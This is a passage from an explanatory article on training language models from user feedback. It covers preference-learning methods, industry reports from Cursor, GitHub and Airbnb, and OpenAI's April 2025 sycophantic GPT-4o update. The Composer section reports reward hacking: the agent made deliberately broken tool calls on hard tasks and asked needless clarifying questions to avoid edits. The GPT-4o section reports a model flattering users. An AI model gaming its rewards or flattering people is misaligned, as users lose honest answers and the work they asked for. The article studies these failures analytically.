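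*RLVF* (2024), a paper about training on written feedback, derives a related result for pairs of answers written before and after the feedback. With β at 1, the optimal model behaves like the model that had seen the feedback. With a smaller β, it exaggerates the difference the feedback made, so a request for shorter answers could produce answers shorter than requested.

Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for π* gives each answer's reward as β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. If we put this into the formula for predicting choices, the extra term cancels, and the loss for a chosen answer a and a rejected answer b is:

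loss = −log σ(β log[π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)] − β log[π(b | x)/π₀(b | x)])

This method, called direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the chatbot directly on the pairs without having it write new answers during training.

### Learning from single good or bad labels

Users mostly see one answer at a time, so their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't come in pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO for such labels. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO compares two quantities:

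- d = log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], which shows how much more likely the labelled answer has become since training began.
- z, the divergence between the new model and the old one, which serves as the reference point.

It then gives each example a value v:

for a good answer: v = λ₊ σ(β(d − z))

for a bad answer: v = λ₋ σ(β(z − d))

λ₊ and λ₋ set how much good and bad examples count, and β sets how quickly the value levels off as d moves away from z. The loss for each example is its λ minus v. To lower the loss, training has to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to the model's general drift. If it raises a good answer's probability only by changing the model's behaviour across the board, z rises as well and cancels the gain. Calculating z exactly would be slow, so the researchers estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

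Complaints far outnumber praise in chat logs, and the two weights help correct for this imbalance. When there are ten bad examples for every good one, the paper recommends setting λ₋ to 1 and λ₊ between 10 and 15. When the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and adjusted the weights, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model still did better than one trained by DPO on all the pairs.

KTO also barely changes the weights for examples whose d is far above or far below z, because σ is almost flat there. The model may therefore learn little when someone clicks the wrong thumb by mistake, but it may also learn little from a correct label on a hard example. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on standard research datasets, mostly by splitting pairs into single labels, so their results don't show how well it works on ratings from a live product.

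### Learning from a follow-up message

A thumbs-down contains much less information than a sentence about what went wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the whole sentence, and need neither a reward model nor a rewritten answer. Their method, called self-distillation, relies on the fact that a model can often see its mistake once the user has pointed it out. It works as follows:

1. Take from the log the conversation x, the answer y and the user's next message, o.
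2. Run the model over y and record the probability it gives to each token.
3. Add o to the prompt, marked as a future message that should guide the answer, and run the same model over the same y again.
4. Compare the two probabilities of each token, and change the weights so that the model, without seeing o, moves towards the second set.

The comparison for each token is:

A = log[π(token | x, o, earlier tokens)/π(token | x, earlier tokens)]

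Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. In an example from the paper, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The model answers yes and then adds a sentence, and the user complains. When the complaint is included in the model's context, "yes" is still a likely start, but the rest of the answer becomes unlikely. If the probability of the comma after "yes" fell from 60% to 5% (invented figures), A would be log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5. Training would then discourage the comma but not the "yes".

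The researchers also looked at follow-ups unrelated to the answer, such as a sum typed after a request for an email. In these examples, A stayed close to zero, so the model would have learned almost nothing from them. This is useful with real logs, where many messages change the subject. But the method can't help if the model doesn't understand the complaint, and it can't tell an honest correction from a manipulative one.

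The main experiment used WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. About 6,000 had no follow-up. The other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 examples, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and the next message. The researchers trained four small models on these examples and compared each model with its original version. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions, and the Arena-Hard column covers difficult maths and coding prompts.

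| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small. The one large gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, came from Qwen3-4B, the model the researchers also used to tune the learning rate (the size of each update). When they trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, its AlpacaEval score rose by only 1.4 points and its Arena-Hard score fell by 0.6. Selecting conversations that contain feedback therefore seems to help, though training on unselected ones did little harm. The only other training method they tried on these logs was imitation, which made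 Qwen3-4B worse, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-distillation beats DPO or KTO.

In a separate test with a simulated user who wanted short, casual summaries, the model's answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. The same model played both the user and the judge, and its complaints were probably clearer and more consistent than real people's.

### Rewriting answers and using a user's history

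In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned WildChat conversations into preference pairs for DPO. They tried two methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. In the first, the model used the user's follow-up message to rewrite an unsatisfactory answer, and training favoured the rewrite over the original. The second method doesn't require the user to complain. The model wrote 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scored them using a short profile of the user based on their earlier chats. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair.

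The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model judge how 100 WildChat users would have rated the new answers against ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons. Training on the rewrites raised this to 52.0%, and the profile-based method raised it to 51.3%.

Only part of the improvement came from the users' feedback, though. When the model rewrote its answers without seeing the follow-ups, the trained version won 46.3%, so the follow-ups account for about 6 of the 19.5 points gained. Training with a reward model that ignored the user's profile gave 47.9%, so the profiles added 3.4 points. On AlpacaEval, the follow-ups made almost no difference after adjusting for length (35.2% with them and 34.7% without). Ten human judges preferred the two methods to the untrained Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, but they didn't compare them with the versions that ignored users'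 feedback or profiles.

The logs needed heavy filtering. Training on the rewrites improved the users' simulated ratings by about 23 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it. Part of the filter was a reward model that discarded any rewrite scoring below the original, so the method still relied on a reward model's scores to determine which complaints to follow.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues also had Llama write new versions of the assistant's replies, but they kept the users' original messages. A user may therefore be complaining about something in ChatGPT's answer that isn't in Llama's. The paper's improvement on reasoning tests, from 26.5% to 31.8%, came from training with simulated users, who pointed to the faulty step in a maths solution without correcting it.

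### Which parts of a complaint should change the default?

As Liu and colleagues suspected, training on complaints may teach a model to add things that only one person wanted. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to prevent it by splitting each follow-up into separate points and asking how each relates to the original request:

- **Fix:** every fully correct answer must meet this point, such as a length limit the user had already set.
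- **Refinement:** a correct answer could meet this point but doesn't have to. An analogy from the kitchen is the paper's example.
- **Nothing to learn:** the point is unclear, conflicts with the request or asks for something new, such as a poem.

The model being trained sorts the points itself. In real users' logs, Qwen3-8B classed only 19% of the points as fixes, while it classed 43% as refinements and 38% as offering nothing to learn.

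Li and colleagues then train two adapters, small sets of extra weights, on the same fixed model. The first learns the fixes by self-distillation, with a second term in the loss that keeps it close to the original model. The second reads the request and the finished answer, then leaves the answer alone or suggests a refinement for the first to carry out. The second adapter is trained on cases that need changes and cases that don't. In a test with another model, it changed only 12% of answers on AlpacaEval.

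They trained Qwen3-8B on 15,000 logged interactions from WildFB, another dataset derived from WildChat:

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
| Self-distillation from whole follow-ups | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| Fixes only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 |
| Fixes and refinements, both built into the default | 82.9 | 44.6 | 62.2 |
| Fixes in the default, refinements handled separately | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |

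For this model, building refinements into the default was worse than discarding them, which fits Liu and colleagues' suspicion. But with the study's other model, Ministral3-14B, it was slightly better than discarding them, so the evidence is mixed. Handling refinements separately gave the best IFEval and AlpacaEval scores with both models.

In the second row, the same method made the same base model worse, which conflicts with Kleine Buening and colleagues' results. The two groups selected different conversations from WildChat. Li and colleagues also trained an adapter with the learning rate from the original experiments, although they used a rate ten times as high for their own method. A low rate alone would be more likely to leave a model unchanged than to harm it, so the cause of the decline is unclear. Self-distillation from whole follow-ups may depend heavily on which conversations are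 used.

### Why old logs are harder to learn from

Logged answers usually come from an earlier version of the model or, in these experiments, from another company's model, so they are off-policy. If the model in training already uses the right column name, it learns little from a complaint about skipped donors, and the log contains no reaction to the new mistakes the model makes instead.

There is a mathematical problem as well. Reinforcement learning needs an average over answers the current model would write, but the log contains answers drawn from a different distribution. In principle, a developer can correct for this by multiplying each example by a weight:

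weight = π(y | x)/π_log(y | x)

π_log(y | x) is the probability that the model which produced the log would write y. Public chat logs don't include these probabilities, so Kleine Buening and colleagues trained without the correction and acknowledge that this biases their objective. Early on, they tried approximating the missing probabilities by training a model to imitate the logged answers, but it made no meaningful difference.

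Even with the right probabilities, the weights can become too large to be useful. If the current model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability only 5% higher than the old model did, that answer's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A few examples like that would swamp all the others.

Li and colleagues derive a limit on how far an update from old logs can differ from the on-policy update:

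difference ≤ 2G × TV

G is the largest possible effect of a single example on the weights. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the partly written answers in the log differ from those the current model would produce. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The two updates are therefore nearly the same when the logs are fresh, but can point in opposite directions when the logs are very old.

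Li and colleagues also ran a two-round test with simulated users. After training on a first batch of logs, each model answered new requests, received feedback on its answers and trained again. Their full method gained 3.9 points in the first round and 1.8 in the second, while self-distillation from whole follow-ups gained 0.9 and then 0.5. A second round can therefore still help, but the test doesn't show that fresh logs are better than old ones, because no model trained on old logs in the second round. The answers in the first batch also came from the same base model, so they weren't really off-policy.

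Off-policy training can still work well. DPO and KTO normally learn from answers collected in advance. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that even a simplified reinforcement learning method trained on stored answers, with rewards of only +1 and −1, matched DPO on every model they tried except the largest.

A developer can also have the current model generate new answers to old prompts, as Jin and colleagues did with their profile-based method. These answers are on-policy, but no user has reacted to them, so a reward model has to estimate how users would react. To get real reactions to the current model's answers, the developer has to deploy that model and train on the new logs before they go out of date.

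## Does training on use make the next version better?

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, deploys new checkpoints and trains on users' reactions to them several times a day. It has published results for its autocomplete model, Tab, and its coding agent, Composer. GitHub and Airbnb have also reported gains from data that people produced while working. All three companies measured their own products, so they had an interest in good results. Even an accurate result may not show that the data caused the improvement or that people were better off.

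### Cursor's autocomplete model

Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab tries to predict the next edit. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor gets a lot of quick feedback on its suggestions.

Tab also has to know when to show nothing, because sometimes the code gives no clue to what the programmer will do next. One solution is a separate filter. According to Jain, an outside programmer found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back, using reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of the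 reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, because its expected reward is 0.15, but show nothing if the chance is 10%, because the expected reward is then −0.15. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

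To keep the data on-policy, Cursor releases a new checkpoint for each round of updates. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jain wrote. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them.

Those two figures nearly cancel out. Suppose the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. The new one would show 79, and users would accept about 38% of them, or 30 again. Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. Dropping 21 suggestions that nobody wanted would by itself have raised the acceptance rate by 27%, so Tab seems mainly to have learned when not to make a suggestion. That helps users, since unwanted suggestions are distracting, but it doesn't show that Tab became better at predicting edits.

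Users' reactions probably caused the change, because the reward was based on them and the model changed in the way that was rewarded. However, Jain doesn't explain how Cursor compared the two models or what else differed between them.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer does larger jobs than Tab. A user describes a task, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete it. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding sessions, which reproduce the computer well but not the person using it. Jackson and colleagues, the Cursor engineers who described the live training in March 2026, wanted to learn from real users for that reason. Their cycle has five steps:

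1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. Turn users' responses into rewards.
3. Calculate how to adjust all the model's weights, and apply the changes.
4. Run the new checkpoint through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. Release it if the results are good, and start again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so the data comes from the version being trained or a very recent one. Even then, the rewards are so noisy that the engineers need large batches of interactions to make progress. They expect that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

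The team tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test and reported three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or error ranges, or say how long the test ran. If 10% of users' messages had expressed dissatisfaction before (an invented figure), a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to about 9.7%. A conventional statistical test would need roughly 140,000 messages from each version to detect such a small change reliably. Cursor has enough traffic for that, so chance probably isn't the main reason to doubt the result.

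The measures are harder to interpret. An edit may stay in the code because it works or because nobody has noticed a bug in it. The share of edits that stay can also rise if the model attempts only easy ones, and the table doesn't show how many edits each version made. Users may send dissatisfied messages less often because they are happier or because they give up without complaining. A shorter wait is a clear benefit if Composer does the same work, but the engineers don't explain why it got faster.

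The test is better evidence about what caused the changes. If the live training was the only difference between the two versions, it was the cause. But the test can't show whether users' data was better than the alternatives. To find that out, Cursor would also have had to test a version that received the same amount of extra training in simulated sessions.

Simulated sessions remain central to Composer's development. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor first trained it further on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. Composer's overall progress is therefore poor evidence for the value of live feedback.

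The tests in step 4 have limits too. They include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Its tasks are more realistic than those in many public tests, with short, vague requests and a median of 181 changed lines of code. But Cursor's engineers aren't typical of its customers, so a checkpoint could pass and still be worse for people who do other kinds of work.

### How Composer exploited its rewards

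Composer learned at least two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward.

On hard tasks, Composer did better on average by making a broken call than by making an honest attempt. Suppose success gets a reward of 1, failure gets −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt gets an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6. An attempt with a broken call was discarded and didn't affect the update, which is equivalent to a reward of 0. Training therefore made broken calls more likely on hard tasks, whether or not the model intended to cheat. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping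 the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This exploit was harder to recognise because asking a question is often the right thing to do. Without a correction, the share of responses in which Composer edited code would have fallen steeply. The engineers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, though they don't give the new formula.

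Tab's reward also makes showing no suggestion safer than showing a risky one. That suits autocomplete, because the programmer hasn't asked for anything and can keep typing. A Composer user has asked for work to be done, so Composer's reward has to penalize unnecessary questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a greater risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't done, so each hack works like a bug report for the training system. They say this holds if the reward captures what users want, but in both of their examples it didn't. Users who got needless questions may well have been annoyed, but the reward didn't reflect that enough to stop the behaviour, so the engineers had to find and fix the problem.

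Simulated training has similar problems. Cursor found that Composer 2 sometimes started to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to ignore every tool except the terminal. In live training, a model can also learn to exploit errors in how the company logs reactions or converts them into rewards.

### Feedback on longer tasks

Most Composer users currently react to a suggested edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with the user returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging a finished result instead of a single edit.

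Even clear feedback on a whole job can be hard to learn from. If an agent has taken 200 steps and the program doesn't work, the user's complaint may not show which step was wrong. The five-hour cycle could also end before the user comes back, so the feedback would apply to a checkpoint that Cursor had already replaced. Cursor says it is adapting its loop to feedback on whole jobs.

### GitHub's acceptance rates

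GitHub said training Copilot's models on data from Microsoft employees had brought "meaningful improvements, including increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". It gave no figures and didn't describe the comparison. It was asking customers to share their data at the time, so it had a reason to present the results favourably.

Another Copilot model suggests a programmer's next edit. GitHub reports that its engineers first trained the model on pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. That version did worse than an ordinary language model and tended to leave unfinished code alone. The engineers then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers, which also showed intermediate steps and abandoned edits. The model trained on these sessions was the first to beat the ordinary models. GitHub also found that a smaller set of carefully selected sessions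 worked better than a larger, less selective one.

That is reasonable evidence that a model can learn something from records of people at work that it doesn't learn from finished code. It's less clear how much such records contributed to the later releases, which GitHub A/B tested in 2025 against the versions they replaced. The last column below is calculated from the others, assuming that the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users accepted.

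| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | about 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | about −4% |

The April release produced more suggestions that people wanted. In May and November, acceptance rates rose even more, but the number of accepted suggestions stayed flat or fell slightly. As with Tab, the main benefit was fewer interruptions. Programmers had complained that the model made too many suggestions, so this was probably an improvement for most, although others had asked for a more assertive model.

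Several other changes could explain the November result. GitHub shortened the prompts, reused more stored calculations to speed up responses, and added training data written by larger models. After the early releases, it had also started using reinforcement learning with a large reasoning model as the judge, so those rewards didn't come from users. Nearly 30 candidates had failed to replace the May model over the summer. With that many tests, a later candidate may pass partly through luck, and GitHub gives no error ranges.

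GitHub has said that it optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, it now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code, and a new model raised that number by 20%. This measure excludes suggestions that programmers accept and soon delete, but it still counts faulty code that they keep.

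### Airbnb's support staff

Airbnb's customer-support staff use a model that suggests replies, and they decide whether to send them. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had 40 staff members label the model's suggestions while handling customers' cases. For each case, the staff compared two suggested replies, recorded whether they would use one and why, rated the documents the model had relied on, and added any information it had missed. Together they labelled more than 5,000 cases, with each person labelling about 11 a day.

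The researchers compared the existing system with two versions that had further training. One was trained on labels that people had made offline, in spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool, and the other on labels from live work. The researchers used the earlier 90% of the data for training and the later 10% for testing.

| Version | Relevant documents found | Helpfulness | Match with staff's citations | Correctness |
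|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.097 | 0.851 |
| Offline labels | 0.670 | 0.691 | 0.112 | 0.868 |
| Live labels | 0.708 | 0.713 | 0.134 | 0.882 |

This study is more informative than Cursor's or GitHub's reports because the middle row shows the effect of offline labels alone. They produced 0.033 of the 0.055 total rise in helpfulness, so collecting labels during live work accounts for at most 40% of the gain. The true share may be smaller, because the test cases also came from the live system and may favour a model trained on labels collected there.

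Live labels were more consistent than offline ones and faster to put to use. Reviewers checked whether each label agreed with what the staff member had told the customer. For document ratings, agreement was 92% with live labels and 44% with offline ones. Updating the models took three months with offline labels and weeks with live ones.

Helpfulness scores came from two automatic judges that each agreed with experts about 80% of the time. People also compared the replies directly, and preferred the new system's to the old one's by 60% to 33%. Staff used the new system's suggestions 4.5% more often. However, Zhao and colleagues leave customer satisfaction and the time taken to resolve cases to future work, so their study doesn't show whether Airbnb's customers were better off.

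One of their experiments found a conflict between two reactions, since people can like a reply and still find it unsuitable to send. When they trained the model on replies that staff clearly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred replies that staff had also decided to use, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but the citation score rose to 0.137.

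Airbnb's results are probably a poor guide to what a company can learn from ordinary chatbot users. Airbnb's support staff know its policies, can check a customer's booking, and label replies as part of their job. The researchers warn that staff may tire of labeling, and that the study was too short to show whether they do.

The benefit also depended on the model. With the live labels, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's helpfulness score rose from 0.379 to 0.606, while a 70-billion-parameter model's rose only from 0.632 to 0.644. Hancock and colleagues' self-feeding chatbot likewise gained less from its deployment data when it started with more human conversation.

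### Do more users keep making a product better?

A flywheel keeps turning only if each additional group of users still brings a useful improvement and that improvement attracts more users. Economists have studied both steps in search engines, which use past clicks to rank results for later searches.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz ran the same queries through the same algorithm using between 0.1% and 100% of its data on past searches. Human assessors then rated the results for 493 queries without knowing the source of the results. Quality stopped improving at about 20% of the data for popular queries, but was still rising at 100% for rare ones. Rare queries, each searched about once a week, made up 74% of the traffic.

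Assessors rated Cliqz's results for popular queries about as highly as Google's. For rare queries, Cliqz did much worse, while Google's quality fell only slightly. The experiment shows that more data would have helped a small company, at least with rare queries. It can't show whether Cliqz would have caught up with Google, or whether Google would still benefit from more users.

A search engine seems to gain less from each additional search as it grows. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used internal records from Microsoft's Bing to estimate how often people click on results for a new query as more people search for it. Each doubling of the searches adds about the same amount, so going from 10,000 searches to 20,000 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. They predict that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through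 rate only from 23.5% to 24.8%, even though Google's share of US desktop searches is about eight times Bing's. They call this prediction speculative because it rests on strong assumptions.

The second step, from a better product to more users, was also weak. In an experiment with people who had agreed to try Bing, Allcott and colleagues secretly reversed the order of its search results for some of them. These people noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall could have been chance, though the true effect could also have been as large as 9 points. In the researchers' model, the feedback from users to data to quality amplified other changes in market share by only about 1%. Some of the researchers had previously worked at Microsoft Research, and one had consulted for Google.

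Other studies disagree about how much data matters:

- Lei, Chen and Sen (2024), in *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, randomly removed a smaller search engine's access to the market leader's autocomplete service, in a trial with over 2 million users. As Klein and colleagues report, clicks on search suggestions fell by 4.6%. The service reflects the leader's algorithm as well as its data, so the fall isn't due to data alone.
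- Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found in records from Yahoo that a search engine learns faster from many users when it also knows more about each one. Studies that only count searches may therefore underestimate the advantage of a large company.
- Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, found little evidence that search results became less accurate when companies stored their logs for less time. That suggests a long history of data may not give a company a lasting lead.

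Old data still helped at Airbnb, however. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the system on a mixture of old and new labels, it ranked documents 4% more precisely on recent cases and 8% more precisely on older ones than when they used only new labels.

Language models may not follow the same curve as search engines. People seldom send a chatbot exactly the same long request, so much of its traffic may resemble the rare queries for which Cliqz still needed more data. But a language model can apply what it learns from one request to many others worded differently, so it may need fewer examples of each.

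More users would also make the rewards less noisy, though with diminishing returns, since halving the random error takes four times as many independent reactions. Cursor's Tab receives about 33 million requests in two hours. With ten times as many users, Cursor might be able to update Tab more often, but it would probably learn little more about common edits in popular programming languages. The extra data would be more useful for a language that only a few hundred Cursor customers write in.

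## What went wrong with the April 2025 ChatGPT update?

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update four days later because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it went ahead with the release because users in an A/B test liked the new version.

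OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short account from the week the update was withdrawn. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, is longer and covers training and testing. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and adds an account of the decision to launch.

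### From release to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. Its *Model Release Notes* described better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes" to the way the model responded. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the update had improved both intelligence and personality. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that he also admitted it still "glazes too much" (slang for heaping on praise).

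Users started complaining immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged behaviour more worrying than flattery, saying the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

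After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, late on Sunday 27 April. Changing the prompt is quick because the weights stay the same, but that also limits what the change can fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin, who pointed out that a model trained to be sycophantic has the behaviour in its weights.

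On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

### The cause, according to OpenAI

In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a more specific post on 2 May, it said the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't explain what the primary signal measured.

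OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It published no test that isolated the effect of any one change. One such test would be to train one version without the new reward, another without the memory changes, and so on, and compare how sycophantic the versions were.

Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times that teams at OpenAI had examined the update's components and concluded that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The new reward is therefore the most likely main cause, though nobody has published a figure for how much it contributed.

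The evidence that memory contributed to the sycophancy is the weakest. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made it worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reported, without that qualification, that memory had made the effect even stronger.

It also isn't clear how new this use of ratings was. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used them this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But in its first post, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of shaping a model's behaviour. Perhaps OpenAI had used ratings in training before, but not as a separate reward.

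### How a new reward can tip the balance

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about a weak business plan. It can answer candidly or flatter the user, and two reward signals score the answers as follows (all the figures are invented):

| Answer | Primary reward | User feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If user feedback carries a share w of the total weight, the combined scores are:

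Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The candid and flattering answers score equally when w, the weight on user feedback, is one third. When the weight is 30%, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. When it is 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

Adding user feedback to the reward can make a model more flattering even if the developer doesn't reduce the weight of the primary reward. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and feedback has a weight of 0.6, feedback makes up 37.5% of the total weight, which can be enough for flattering responses to score highest.

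Even these narrow margins matter when β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the old model, is small. If β is 0.01 and the old model gave each answer half the time, the optimal model flatters the user 12% of the time when feedback has 30% of the weight and 98% of the time when it has 40%.

The same example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. If user feedback still counts for 30% of the reward, and a memory feature lets the flattering answer mention the user's past successes, raising its feedback score from 0.9 to 1, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.71. The candid answer would still win without the memory feature, or without the feedback reward, when only the primary reward would count. A developer who tested each change separately would therefore approve both.

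OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one model, and then evaluates that model before launch. Only the tests of the combined model could reveal a problem caused by combining the adjustments.

### Why the tests missed it

The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions to test maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, generally looked good. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

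The safety tests that OpenAI could use to stop a launch were mostly designed to detect harm caused by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that encouraged an ordinary user's bad idea. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a release.

The update looked like a success in the A/B test, where OpenAI tried a few candidates on users. Four employees told The New York Times that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

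But the A/B test also relied on users' reactions, so it had much the same bias as the new reward. If training on thumbs-ups makes a model more flattering, a test that counts thumbs-ups can score that flattery as an improvement.

The enthusiasm in the test and the anger after the launch don't necessarily conflict. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users", who may have differed from the people in the test. People may also enjoy flattery in one answer but tire of it after two days. OpenAI hasn't published the ratings from the days after launch, so the average user may have continued to like the update.

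Meta's A/B test did catch a failure. Nie and colleagues report that a reward model rated the replies of version 12 of Meta's character model higher in 70.7% of comparisons, but people's engagement with the characters fell. The test was useful because it measured engagement, which the reward model had predicted wrongly, but it wouldn't have caught flattery that kept people chatting.

Meta's researchers also found reasons not to use predicted thumbs-ups as a direct reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and the paper links this to ChatGPT's problem. Users also tended to rate the final answer rather than the useful clarifying questions before it, so a model trained to predict ratings favoured long answers over questions. After version 12, Meta used predicted thumbs-ups only as additional scores when choosing replies for the next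 model to imitate.

### The testers' warning

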